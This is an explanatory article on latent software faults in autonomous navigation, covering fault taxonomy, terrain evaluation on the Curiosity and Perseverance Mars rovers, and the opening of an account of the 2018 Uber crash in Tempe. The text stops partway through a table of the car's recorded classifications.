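# Latent faults in autonomous navigation and their detection before deployment

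## How a vehicle that senses a hazard can still drive into it

Autonomous navigation is a vehicle's ability to find its way and avoid obstacles without anyone steering it. Planetary rovers, robotaxis, lunar landers and warehouse robots all use a large body of software to turn sensor readings into motion, and software of that size contains defects that its developers have not found. A latent fault is one of these defects that has not yet caused a visible malfunction, either because the conditions that trigger it have not occurred or because something else in the system has cancelled its effect. It can stay in a vehicle for years, through testing and normal service.

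Some crashes happen because the vehicle did not sense correctly. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Resilience, a Japanese lunar lander that came down hard in June 2025 after its laser range finder began to output wrong altitudes. In other crashes, the vehicle detected the hazard, but there was a fault in an intermediate component, meaning any software stage between the sensors and the motion commands. Uber's test car had detected the woman it killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Waymo robotaxi had detected the utility pole it hit in 2024.

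### From sensor to brakes

The conventional design splits driving into stages, and each stage uses the previous one's output. Autoware's *reference implementation*, the published design of an open-source driving system, shows the usual order.

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce images and clouds of points, and a localization module works out where the vehicle is on its map. Detection turns each frame of sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, orientation and velocity. Tracking links detections across frames, so the pedestrian becomes one object with a history. Classification labels the object as, for example, a pedestrian, cyclist or car. Prediction uses the track and the label to estimate where the pedestrian will go in the next few seconds. The planner in Autoware then receives a list of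 objects with their class, shape and predicted paths, along with more primitive obstacle points, a grid that marks areas hidden from view, and the state of the traffic lights.

Before the planner chooses a path, the software must estimate how bad it would be to touch each object or patch of ground. On a rover, this stage is called terrain evaluation, and it turns a map of the ground into a cost map, a grid in which each cell holds a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. Road vehicles need a similar estimate of the damage a collision would do, since a plastic bag and a concrete block can be the same size but require different responses. The planner then compares candidate paths and picks one, usually the one with the lowest total cost, and the controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

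The description of the hazard gets shorter each time one stage of the system passes it to the next. An image with millions of values becomes an object with a few dozen, and may end as a single number in a cost map. A planner that works from that number cannot recover the detail that was in the image.

Newer systems merge some of the stages. A learned planner in Autoware takes the tracked objects as input and skips the prediction stage. Other learned planners generate dozens of candidate trajectories and use a ranking model to choose among them. The choice still depends on a score, but engineers didn't write the scoring rule.

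### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a defect (a fault), its internal effect (an error) and its visible result (a failure). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. It becomes active when the component receives a particular input, called the activation pattern, and most internal faults alternate between the two states.

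Whether a problem counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a terrain evaluator outputs a wrong score, the evaluator has failed, and the score is an external fault for the planner. If the system is the whole rover, the wrong score is an internal error, and the rover has not failed yet.

Avižienis and colleagues also recognize that a system can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification did not describe what the system should do. Some faults begin as deliberate choices. A developer might raise a detection threshold to stop a car from braking for steam and shadows. That may be a sensible trade-off, and people often recognize such a choice as a fault only after a failure.

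The car industry uses "latent fault" more narrowly. Its functional safety standard, the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018), addresses hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. In the same tradition, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker Microchip's safety documentation, defines a latent fault as a multiple-point fault that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not perceive within a set interval. "Multiple-point" means that the fault does harm only in combination with another, independent fault. The typical example is a broken error detector, which endangers nobody by itself but lets the next error pass unnoticed.

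That definition does not fit a routine that runs exactly as written but gives a dangerous rock a low score, since nothing has malfunctioned. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with such cases. It concerns functional insufficiencies and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes these insufficiencies as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an example of each: an incomplete specification of following distance, which results in the car driving too close to the one in front, and a radar with limited range.

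An insufficiency produces dangerous behaviour only in some circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes the definition of a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" of the system's hazardous reaction. The term means much the same as "activation pattern" in the older vocabulary.

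Insufficiencies seem to be a larger problem on the road than system faults. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2021. A disengagement occurs when automated driving stops and a person takes over. The paper attributes five times as many disengagements to insufficiencies as to system faults. The ratio is rough because company reports vary widely in detail and the researchers counted a system fault only where a report clearly named one.

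Here "latent fault" has the wide sense of any defect in design, code or data that has not yet caused a failure, whichever of the two standards a carmaker would classify it under.

### Two paths and a rock

A small example shows how such a fault can stay hidden. A rover has to reach a point 10 m ahead, and a rock lies on the straight line. It can also take a clear detour. The planner computes the cost of each path as

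cost = length in metres + 20 × hazard score,

where the score runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). The rock deserves a 1.0. A fault in terrain evaluation gives it 0.1.

| Score for the rock | Length of detour | Cost of straight path | Cost of detour | What the rover does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (correct) | 14 m | 10 + 20 = 30 | 14 | Goes round |
| 0.1 (faulty) | 14 m | 10 + 2 = 12 | 14 | Hits the rock |
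| 0.1 (faulty) | 11 m | 10 + 2 = 12 | 11 | Goes round |

In the middle row, the rover drives into a rock that it had logged as detected. In the last row, the fault is just as active and the score is just as wrong, but the rover behaves perfectly, so anyone watching would count the drive as a success.

The arithmetic also shows exactly when the rover will crash. It goes straight whenever 20 times the score is less than the extra length of the detour. With the correct score, the detour must be more than 20 m longer than the straight path, but with the faulty score, 2 m is enough. The fault therefore changes the rover's behaviour only where the detour adds between 2 and 20 m. On open ground with a few scattered rocks, where going round adds half a metre, a test team could drive for months without encountering such a detour. Where there are no rocks of this kind, the fault is dormant and the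 score is not wrong.

An error is masked when something cancels its effect before it reaches the outside. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system nearly always has some unplanned redundancy, which can stop an error from becoming a failure just as planned redundancy does. Here, the short detour is such a redundancy. An error can also be masked if there is time to compensate for it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that a detector which misses an obstacle in a single frame may cause a moment without braking, which harder braking afterwards can make up for. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle, no later braking will be enough.

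Designers also deliberately mask some faults. Autoware's object recognition includes an interpolator that uses the tracker to fill in when the detector's output suddenly disappears. This makes the vehicle safer in the moment, but a failing detector may go unnoticed.

The crash in the middle row is also silent, because every component keeps running and none reports a problem. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for one in which the system delivers no output, and in their terms the rover's crash would be an "unsignaled" failure. The usage here is closer to that of Or (2026), who founded a company in the field. His review, *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, calls a failure silent when the system stays operational while carrying out an action that is invalid in the real world. His example is a warehouse robot with a stale map, which the planner and then the motor controller both accept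 as good. His definition also includes sensing failures, so it is broader than the cases discussed here.

### Not perceiving and not acting

In one of the road-test videos that Fu and colleagues studied, a car was turning right at a T-junction when its cameras and software correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian. It did not predict that the person would cross, so it did not slow down, and the driver took over. Better cameras would not have helped, because the error was in the prediction. The researchers sorted the wrong outputs they had seen into 16 types, five of which involved no sensor: a wrong predicted trajectory, a breach of traffic rules, and motion plans that were unsafe, indecisive or contrary to what a human driver would expect.

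How much this matters depends on how good perception already is. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) treats the two problems as separate probabilities. When perception works in that model, the risk of an accident depends entirely on how often the driving policy fails on a hazard detected correctly and on time. In general terms, the risk for each hazard is

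P(late) × P(policy fails, given late) + P(on time) × P(policy fails, given on time).

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle perceives 1 hazard in 100 too late, and its policy fails on 5% of those. The policy fails on only 1 in 1,000 of the hazards perceived in time. Out of 100,000 hazards, that gives 50 accidents after late perception and 99 after timely perception, so about two thirds of the accidents involve a hazard the vehicle perceived in time. Improving perception further would do almost nothing to prevent those.

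Researchers can distinguish perception failures from planning failures if the system reports what it has perceived. *VLAN* (2026), a study of vision-language models in accessible navigation, scores each run separately on whether the model's text names the right obstacle and whether its predicted movement succeeds. If the model names the obstacle correctly but the movement fails, the run counts as a pure planning failure. The two models with the lowest success rates got both wrong in 63.4% and 61.4% of runs, so perception was at least part of their problem. Those runs do not show whether the model would have moved correctly had it recognized the obstacle.

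A hazard that the vehicle has perceived can still drop out of the decision in several ways.

The rover's fault was a wrong score. Learned planners have the same fault, but it is harder to see. The planner in *FlowR2A* (2026) samples 60 candidate trajectories for each scene, and a selector chooses among them. In some scenes, the selector picks one of the few unacceptable trajectories even though most of the 60 are acceptable. On the same test set of recorded driving scenes, the planner in *PlanWAM* (2026) reduced complete failures from 314 to 237, with 87 fewer trajectory selection errors. Selection errors must have made up more than a quarter of the original failures.

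Information can also get lost between stages. If a tracker discards an object's history, prediction has little past motion to extrapolate from. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, an overloaded graphics processor could drop video frames, and objects went missing as a result.

A vehicle can also hit a hazard it has sensed because its software is designed to reject some sensor data. Many systems compare each new reading with a predicted value and discard the reading if the two differ too much. This is a good defence against a broken sensor, but when the sensor is right and the prediction is wrong, the check discards the reading that could have corrected the mistake.

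With wrong priority, the hazard's score is correct but another consideration outweighs it. Suppose the rover gives the rock the full hazard score of 1.0, but a developer has set that score's weight in the cost formula to 3 instead of 20. The straight path's total is now 13, against 14 for the detour, so the rover drives straight and hits the rock. On a road, the competing consideration might be a rule about keeping to the route or a penalty for hard braking.

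Delayed action needs no wrong value anywhere, only a late one. Or gives a formula for the clearance a robot needs in order to stop:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration) + safety margin.

A warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s, with a 0.25 s delay before it brakes at 1.6 m/s², needs 0.95 m to stop, including a 0.2 m margin. Every further half second of delay adds 0.6 m. For a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the same half second adds 7.5 m.

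### Why health checks miss these faults

Vehicles carry software that monitors for problems while they run. The monitor in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, checks whether modules are running, whether their data is intact and arrives at the right rate, how much processor, memory and disk space is in use, and how long the whole processing chain takes. Android's *Health monitoring*, for computers in vehicles, covers whether services are alive and sending heartbeat signals on time.

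The faulty rover would pass all of these checks. Its terrain evaluator is running, the cost map arrives on time and uncorrupted, and 0.1 is a legal value between 0 and 1. The planner adds 10 and 2 to get 12, and correctly picks 12 over 14. Each component handles its input correctly, and the only error is that 0.1 is the wrong value for the rock.

*Anecdotes from Rover Field Operations* (Verma, 2000) describes early examples of this problem. The health monitor that Verma built for Hyperion, a Carnegie Mellon University rover, compared power, temperature, speed and tilt with fixed limits, and relied on each sensor and process to report its own status. At times the satellite positioning became less accurate and nothing flagged it. The estimated position then jumped when the rover switched to dead reckoning, which works out position from the distance and direction travelled, and jumped again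 when good satellite data returned. On another rover, Marsokhod, the two middle wheels sometimes rose above the other four and the vehicle lost traction. Detecting this required looking at the positions of all six wheels together, because checking each wheel separately was not enough.

Fu and colleagues watched 10 hours and 17 minutes of public road-test video from nine makes of automated vehicle and compared the street with the picture on the car's display. They found 71 situations with a wrong output, and judged that 62 of them could have led to a collision or another hazard if the driver had not stepped in or if other road users had behaved differently. The car showed no sign of an internal fault in any of them. The method is limited because it relies on what the display shows and on the viewer's idea of what would have happened next.

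A monitor that checked meaning would need a ground truth to compare against. Detection has one, because a pedestrian is either there or not, and a person can label the image afterwards. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that prediction and planning have none. Several futures are possible at any moment, so a reasonable prediction may not come true. Evaluators can grade a plan only by its quality or by its distance from a preferred policy.

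Duplicating the component does not solve this either. Two copies of the rover's terrain evaluator would both output 0.1 and agree. In ISO's hardware example, a system detects a fault when two temperature sensors differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift the same way, the gap stays small and the check passes.

Components with different designs do better. Fu and colleagues ran three independently developed driving systems through identical simulated traffic. Apollo, the most capable of the three, detected one fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's route, whereas Autoware.Auto had tracked the same cyclist from the edge of the junction. But systems with different designs also disagree when nothing is wrong, so a simple majority vote does not work. The researchers instead propose using each system's planned path and picture of the surroundings to test those of the others.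 They leave evaluating this scheme, in simulation and on the road, to later work.

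## Terrain evaluation on the Curiosity and Perseverance Mars rovers

A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so engineers on Earth cannot stop a rover in time when it meets a hazard. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) usually send one set of driving commands per sol (a Martian day) and learn afterwards how the drive went. They can plan the first stretch from images the rover has already sent. Beyond that, the rover depends on its own terrain evaluation to avoid dangerous ground.

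Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, and Curiosity, which landed in 2012, used an evaluator called GESTALT. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, uses a newer one called ENav. Between them, the two programs have wrongly accepted ground that damaged the vehicle and rejected ground that a human driver could get across.

### How GESTALT scores the ground

GESTALT stands for Grid-based Estimation of Surface Traversability Applied to Local Terrain. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) describes how it worked on Spirit and Opportunity.

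The rover photographs the ground with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby point shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so the software calculates the distance to each point it can match. It discards doubtful matches and sorts the rest into a grid of 20 cm cells.

For each cell, the software fits a flat disc to the surrounding points. The disc is 2.6 m across, slightly wider than the space the rover sweeps when it turns on the spot, so it represents the whole vehicle standing there. The software then takes three measurements:

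- **Step:** the largest height difference between cells within the disc, with a typical limit of 20 cm.
- **Slope:** the tilt of the disc, with a typical limit of 20°.
- **Roughness:** how far the points scatter above and below the disc, with a typical limit of 7 cm.

It converts each measurement to an 8-bit "goodness" value (256 levels) and keeps the lowest of the three, so a level surface cannot make up for a tall step. A single 20 cm rock gives a low value to every disc that contains it, which affects about 130 cells.

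To choose where to drive, the rover then normally evaluates 96 paths, each either an arc or a turn on the spot followed by a straight line. Each path's score is a weighted sum of the goodness of the cells it crosses, adjusted to favour paths that lead towards the goal and need little change in steering. The rover drives a short way along the best path and starts again with new images. If no path scores above a threshold, even after the rover has looked in the opposite direction, the drive ends.

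The step limit was based on the rover's shape. Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues, in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, explain that the wheels could in theory climb a rock more than 35 cm tall, but the body had only 29 cm of clearance on flat ground. A limit of 20 cm left room for tilt, suspension movement and stereo measurement errors. It protected the rover from tipping over or getting stuck on its belly, but did not account for the damage a rock might do to a wheel.

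### ENav and the worst-case check

GESTALT treats the rover as a disc, so it rejects a tall rock even where the wheels could pass on either side of it. ENav (Enhanced Navigation) starts with a similar quick scoring and then checks the position of each wheel. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps.

ENav builds a height map from stereo images and derives a coarser but wider cost map from it. The cost of a cell depends on its tilt, its roughness and the time needed to cross it. The cost is infinite if the tilt is extreme or the cell is in a keep-out zone, an area that the operators have marked as forbidden. In the configuration that Abcouwer and colleagues tested, a path consists of one of 14 initial turns (including no turn) followed by two arcs, each 3 m long and chosen from 11 options. That makes 14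 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each reaching about 6 m ahead. ENav ranks them by driving time, the cost of the cells they cross, and the estimated cost of getting from the end of the path to the goal.

ENav then applies a second program, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), to the paths, starting with the best-scoring one. One ACE check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's processor, and checking every path at 25 cm intervals would take more than three minutes, so ENav stops once it has found enough safe paths and picks the best-scoring of those. The rover drives only the first metre of an arc, or the first 30° of a turn, before the cycle repeats.

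For each wheel, ACE considers an area that covers every place the wheel could be after a short drive, allowing for slip, rather than predicting its exact position. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* calls this area a "wheelbox". ACE finds the lowest and highest ground in each wheelbox and uses them to calculate the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and clearance under the belly. If any of these breaks a limit, ACE rejects the path.

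Suppose a simplified rover has one wheel on each side, 2 m apart. Its belly is midway between them, 60 cm above the line joining the points where the wheels touch the ground. The top of a rock under the belly is at a height of 45 cm. The rover may tilt by at most 16° and must have at least 25 cm of clearance.

| Expected slip | Ground under left wheel | Ground under right wheel | Worst tilt | Worst clearance |
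|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 10 cm | 15 to 40 cm | 11.3° | 22.5 cm |
| High | −10 to 10 cm | 15 to 40 cm | 14.0° | 17.5 cm |

In the first row, the worst tilt occurs with the left wheel at 0 cm and the right wheel at 40 cm. The worst clearance occurs with both wheels at their lowest, the left at 0 cm and the right at 15 cm. The middle of the rover is then at 7.5 cm and its belly at 67.5 cm, which is 22.5 cm above the rock. ACE rejects the path. In the second row, the rover may slip further, so the left wheelbox is larger and includes a hollow 10 cm deep. The worst clearance drops to 17.5 cm, although the terrain has not changed.

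If the height map is correct and every wheel stays inside its box, the real position cannot be worse than these bounds and will usually be better. With both wheels in the middle of their low-slip ranges, the clearance would be about 31 cm, and the rover would have passed over the rock safely. With a limit of 20 cm instead of 25 cm, ACE would have accepted that path and still rejected the one with high slip.

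Olivier Toupet and colleagues at JPL give full details of ENav and its record on Mars in *Enhanced Autonomous Navigation on the Perseverance Mars Rover* (*IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics*, November 2025). The software has a range of up to 15 m on Mars (NASA JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*). Perseverance had driven about 90% of its distance autonomously by October 2024, compared with about 6.2% for Curiosity (Robotics Center, *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars*, 2026).

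The 90% includes some driving in which ENav did not choose the path. According to Verma and colleagues, whose data run to September 2024, the rover steered itself around hazards for 75% of its distance. For another 15%, it mapped the terrain but followed a path sent from Earth regardless of the map.

### Curiosity's wheels

On sol 490, Curiosity's team discovered damage to the rover's aluminium wheels that threatened the mission. The rover had driven 4.6 km of the 20 km it was designed for. In *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, Rankin, Maimone and colleagues trace the initial damage to a type of terrain the rover had not met before, with small, sharp rocks embedded in the ground. When a wheel ran into one of these rocks, the rock did not move. The other wheels kept turning at their commanded speeds and forced that wheel onto the rock's point, which punctured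 the metal.

GESTALT did not measure sharpness. If goodness falls linearly from its maximum on flat ground to zero at a 20 cm step, a 5 cm spike and a smooth 5 cm bump both get three quarters of the maximum. GESTALT rated such rocks as good ground, so the autonomous mode did not avoid them. The code ran as its designers intended, so this is an insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448 and not a malfunction.

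However, autonomous driving cannot have caused most of the damage. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al.) puts Curiosity's total distance in its hazard-avoiding mode at 1,116.7 m by April 2022. Even if all of that had come before sol 490, it would be less than a quarter of the 4.6 km. People planned the rest, and they also sent the rover over these rocks. A test that compared GESTALT's choices with those of expert drivers would have missed the fault, because the experts did not yet know that the rocks were dangerous.

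The team's first measures did not help much. It made GESTALT's settings more conservative, so that a height difference of 20 cm anywhere in a 2.6 m disc ruled the ground out. On sol 677, the software therefore rejected a ridge and turned the rover sharply, then stopped 36.8 m short of the goal because the rover was too close to the ridge. A stricter step limit produces more stops of this kind but does not help the software detect a small sharp rock.

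The team also drove the rover backwards more often, because tests on Earth had shown that this put less force on the wheels. The damage rate on Mars did not fall. Driving backwards required extra turning on the spot, up to a full circle per drive, which added as much as 10 m of travel for the front wheels.

Rankin, Maimone and colleagues credit three later changes with improving wheel health. Scientists learned to predict from orbital data where sharp rocks were likely, and planned routes around them. The daily planners also looked for sharp rocks in the rover's images. From sol 1678, new software adjusted the speed of each wheel to the terrain so that the other wheels no longer pushed a climbing wheel into the rock, but this made drives take about 10% longer. None of these changes enabled GESTALT to recognize sharp rocks, and people continued to mark most keep-out zones by hand.

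### Sand

A better camera and a finer grid might pick out a sharp rock by its shape, but the surface shape of loose sand may reveal nothing about the danger. GESTALT's designers knew this and left such hazards to the human operators.

The operators could not always see them either. Opportunity had crossed many sand ripples without trouble before sol 446, when its wheels sank more than halfway into one. Freeing the rover took more than five weeks. Biesiadecki and colleagues give a clearer example from Spirit's sol 399. On a 16° slope, the rover reached 100% slip, meaning its wheels turned but it made no progress. A few metres further on, it slipped only 20% on a 19° slope, although the surface looked the same.

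*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance had similar trouble at Summerland Trail, on the rim of Jezero Crater. The hill had a moderate slope and resembled ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before, so the planners expected an easy drive. But the soil was much looser, and slip repeatedly stopped the rover's drives. The rover eventually climbed the hill by a route where rocks showed through the sand.

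Because neither the software nor the planners can reliably predict slip, the rovers also measure it as they drive. Visual odometry compares images taken before and after a short step to measure how far the rover moved. The drive stops if this distance is much less than the wheels' rotation implies. This check detects slip only after the wheels are in the sand, but it does not depend on a correct assessment of the terrain. On sol 672, Curiosity was reversing into soft ground when a rise in motor current triggered a slip measurement, which halted the drive. The rover got out within one sol.

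### When the limits were too strict

Before Perseverance landed, its engineers limited the tilt that ENav could plan for to 16°. They based this limit on the worst results of Scarecrow, a test rover for Curiosity, in pure sand dunes. The limit hardly mattered for three years because the crater floor was mostly flat. ENav also handled rocks well. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes how the rover crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed. The rover had crossed some earlier areas without the trouble the team had expected.

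On sol 1096, in March 2024, Perseverance entered terrain where ENav could not find an acceptable path. Several drives ended in a NO PATH fault, which means the software rejected every option. Human planners took over until sol 1159 and sent the rover only as far as they could judge the ground safe from its images. According to Verma and colleagues, these 35 drives averaged 42.89 m, compared with 129.59 m for the mission's 143 autonomous drives.

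The comparison overstates how much the strict limits shortened drives, because the autonomous drives took place on easier ground. The 35 drives covered 1.5 km, which would have taken 12 drives at the average distance per autonomous drive. As a rough upper estimate, the limits therefore added 23 drives.

A group of planners, analysts and ENav developers reviewed the settings. They raised the tilt limit to 20° and reduced the required belly clearance from 25 to 20 cm after confirming that the rover did not need the extra 5 cm. They also doubled a limit on average motor current and corrected how the software calculated slip during turns. The higher tilt limit took effect on sol 1124, but the human-planned driving continued for another 35 sols. Maimone and colleagues mention dense rocks as well as steep slopes, so tilt was probably not the only problem.

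When the rover began to climb towards the crater rim on sol 1244, the same NO PATH fault stopped two drives, and the team raised the tilt limit again, to 24°. The fault did not recur in the following weeks, but four of five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because of excessive slip. ENav now allowed drives on the slope, and the loose sand became apparent only when the rover drove on it.

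### Missed hazards and false alarms

Any single limit involves a compromise. If engineers lower it, ENav rejects more safe ground, and if they raise it, ENav accepts more dangerous ground. The best setting depends on what the two mistakes cost. Suppose that losing the rover would cost L future drives and that refusing a patch of ground costs D drives. If p is the probability that crossing the patch would destroy the rover, refusing is worthwhile when

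p × L > (1 − p) × D, or p > D ÷ (L + D).

If the rover has 1,000 drives left and loses one by refusing a patch of terrain, it should refuse any patch with more than about a 0.1% chance of destroying it. This explains why the engineers began with such cautious limits. But if strict limits lose the rover 23 drives across a whole region, the break-even risk for that region is about 2%. Limits that make sense for an occasional obstacle can be too strict where the rover meets one every few metres.

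False alarms are also easier to notice than missed hazards. A NO PATH fault stops the rover and appears in that day's data, although it does not show whether the hazard was real. Verma and colleagues regard most such faults as normal, because the rover has avoided an obstacle it had not known about. When the evaluator accepts dangerous ground, the drive continues. Damage to Curiosity's wheels accumulated unnoticed until someone saw it in an image.

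Better information can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. From landing until late 2024, ENav used a single table to predict how much the rover would slip at each angle of tilt. On firm ground, the table predicted too much slip, which made the wheelboxes too large and caused needless rejections. Since then, the team has chosen among several tables based on the slip the rover has recently measured in the area, so the wheelboxes can be smaller on firm ground and larger on loose ground.

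As a separate safeguard, the rover checks its measured tilt eight times a second and stops if the tilt exceeds 25°. The engineers did not change this maximum when they raised the planning limits. With a planning limit of 24°, the steepest slope ENav will accept is only 1° below the tilt that stops the rover, compared with 9° at the start of the mission.

### Simulated terrain and test rovers

JPL tests ENav using Monte Carlo simulation, running it on many randomly varied terrains. In Abcouwer and colleagues' set-up, a program called HDSim simulates the rover's motion, how it settles and slips, and the stereo data that ENav receives. The terrains vary in slope and rock coverage. The rover has to reach a goal 80 m away, and it fails if it finds no path, breaks a safety limit or runs out of time.

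Each experiment included 780 trials on complex terrain, meaning slopes above 15° or rocks over more than 7% of the surface. That is enough to estimate the overall success rate usually to within about 2 percentage points, if the true rate is 90%. It is much less useful for finding rare faults, since a fault that causes a failure in 1 out of 1,000 drives has a 46% chance of not appearing in 780 trials. The researchers also gave less weight to very difficult terrains, because these are less common on Mars. This gives a realistic average, but a serious weakness on unusual ground barely affects it.

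More trials would not reveal a hazard that the simulation leaves out. Slope and rock cover do not describe how sharp the rocks are, and Abcouwer and colleagues do not list wheel damage among the failures. A rover could cross a field of sharp rocks in such a simulation and be counted as a success every time.

Before raising the tilt limit to 24°, the team ran thousands of simulated drives, which showed that the rover would still drive safely and successfully. On Mars, the NO PATH faults disappeared, as the team had hoped. The simulations were less useful for predicting how the rover would drive in sand, where it slipped more than expected.

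Physical test rovers can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. During tests in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor area with artificial Martian terrain, a rock became wedged between two wheels of a full-size model of Curiosity and tore one of them. JPL's planning simulation does not directly model wedging. Rankin and colleagues concluded that autonomous navigation would have avoided that rock, which was 50 cm tall, but that a rock 25 to 33 cm tall and of just the right width could still get stuck between the wheels during an autonomous drive with default settings. They considered this unlikely.

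Tests with a rover on Earth have their own limitations. The Mars Yard tests correctly measured the lower forces of driving backwards but did not account for the extra turns that a real mission would need. Scarecrow's results in the dunes were accurate for dunes, but the limit based on them was too strict for other terrain on Mars. Test settings can also differ from those that work best on the mission. For much of Spirit and Opportunity's test programme, engineers used stereo images of 128 × 128 pixels, and they learned only from pictures taken on Mars that 256 × 256 images would give the rovers better maps.

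Sometimes the test rover is not available. In November 2024, JPL was ready to test new driving software for Perseverance, including 12 changes related to ENav. But engineers had removed several wheel motors from the test rover to find out how long the motors would last. The rover could not drive until March 2025, and even then its two middle wheels had no motors. The team ran out of time to test everything before the planned release. It installed the software on Perseverance in August 2025 with the new features switched off where possible, and has been enabling them as it completes the tests.

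### Learning from earlier drives

Machine learning can give ENav information that its geometric measurements lack, but in 2020 Abcouwer and colleagues used it only to put the candidate paths in a better order. For this, they trained a neural network on 9,500 simulated height maps to predict which places ACE would reject. ACE still checked each path before the rover could take it, so a wrong prediction could waste time but could not let the rover take a path that ACE rejected. For the same reason, the network could not protect the rover from a hazard that ACE does not recognize.

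*Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) adds a new hazard score based on predicted slip. The paper uses 43,000 images from about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving, along with a record of how much the rover slipped on the ground they show. From a single image, the model predicts a range of likely slip for each pixel. The hazard score is the larger of the median prediction and the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the model predicts a median slip of 0.1 but a range from 0.05 to 0.6, the score is 0.55. Unfamiliar ground thus gets a high score because the predicted range is wide, even when the median is low.

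ENav averages these scores over each cell of its cost map. An average above a threshold raises the cell's cost, and one above a higher limit makes the cell impassable. The researchers also added a fault, MAX_GLOBAL_HAZARD, which occurs if the rover still tries to enter a cell over the limit. ACE checks the paths as before, so the learned score can rule out ground that ACE would accept but can't make ENav accept a path that ACE rejects.

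Averaging could hide small hazards. If a rock fills a tenth of a cell and scores 0.9, and the rest of the cell scores 0.1, the average is only 0.18.

The researchers tested the model on 35 sols held out from training. They counted a pixel as unsafe if it showed a protruding rock or ground where slip was in the top tenth. Given one unsafe and one safe pixel, the model scored the unsafe one higher 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the best earlier method. At the reported threshold, it found 69.5% of the unsafe pixels, and about one in six of its warnings was false. A hazard usually covers many pixels, so the share of hazards missed may differ from the share of pixels missed.

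They then ran the modified ENav on a test rover on Earth, and the rover steered around boulders. The ground was mostly flat and the rocks were large, so the original ENav could have detected them from their shape. No one has tested whether the new score would keep a rover out of loose sand.

The training data is also limited because the rover has no slip measurements for places it never drove. The researchers instead used rocks and ripples that the planners or ENav had avoided as examples of bad ground. If ENav avoided some of them only because its limits were too strict, the model learns the same excessive caution. The model could also learn to treat the kind of ground that damaged Curiosity's wheels as safe, because the hazard score predicts slip and a wheel can roll over a sharp rock without slipping.

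## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

A Mars rover that finds no safe path can stop and wait for instructions, but a car travelling at 45 mph has only a few seconds to respond. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, the operator, was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

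The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The car was a Volvo XC90 that ATG had fitted with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away. The ADS tracked her until the collision and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

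### What the system recorded

The ADS could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. Its data show how it classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
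| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

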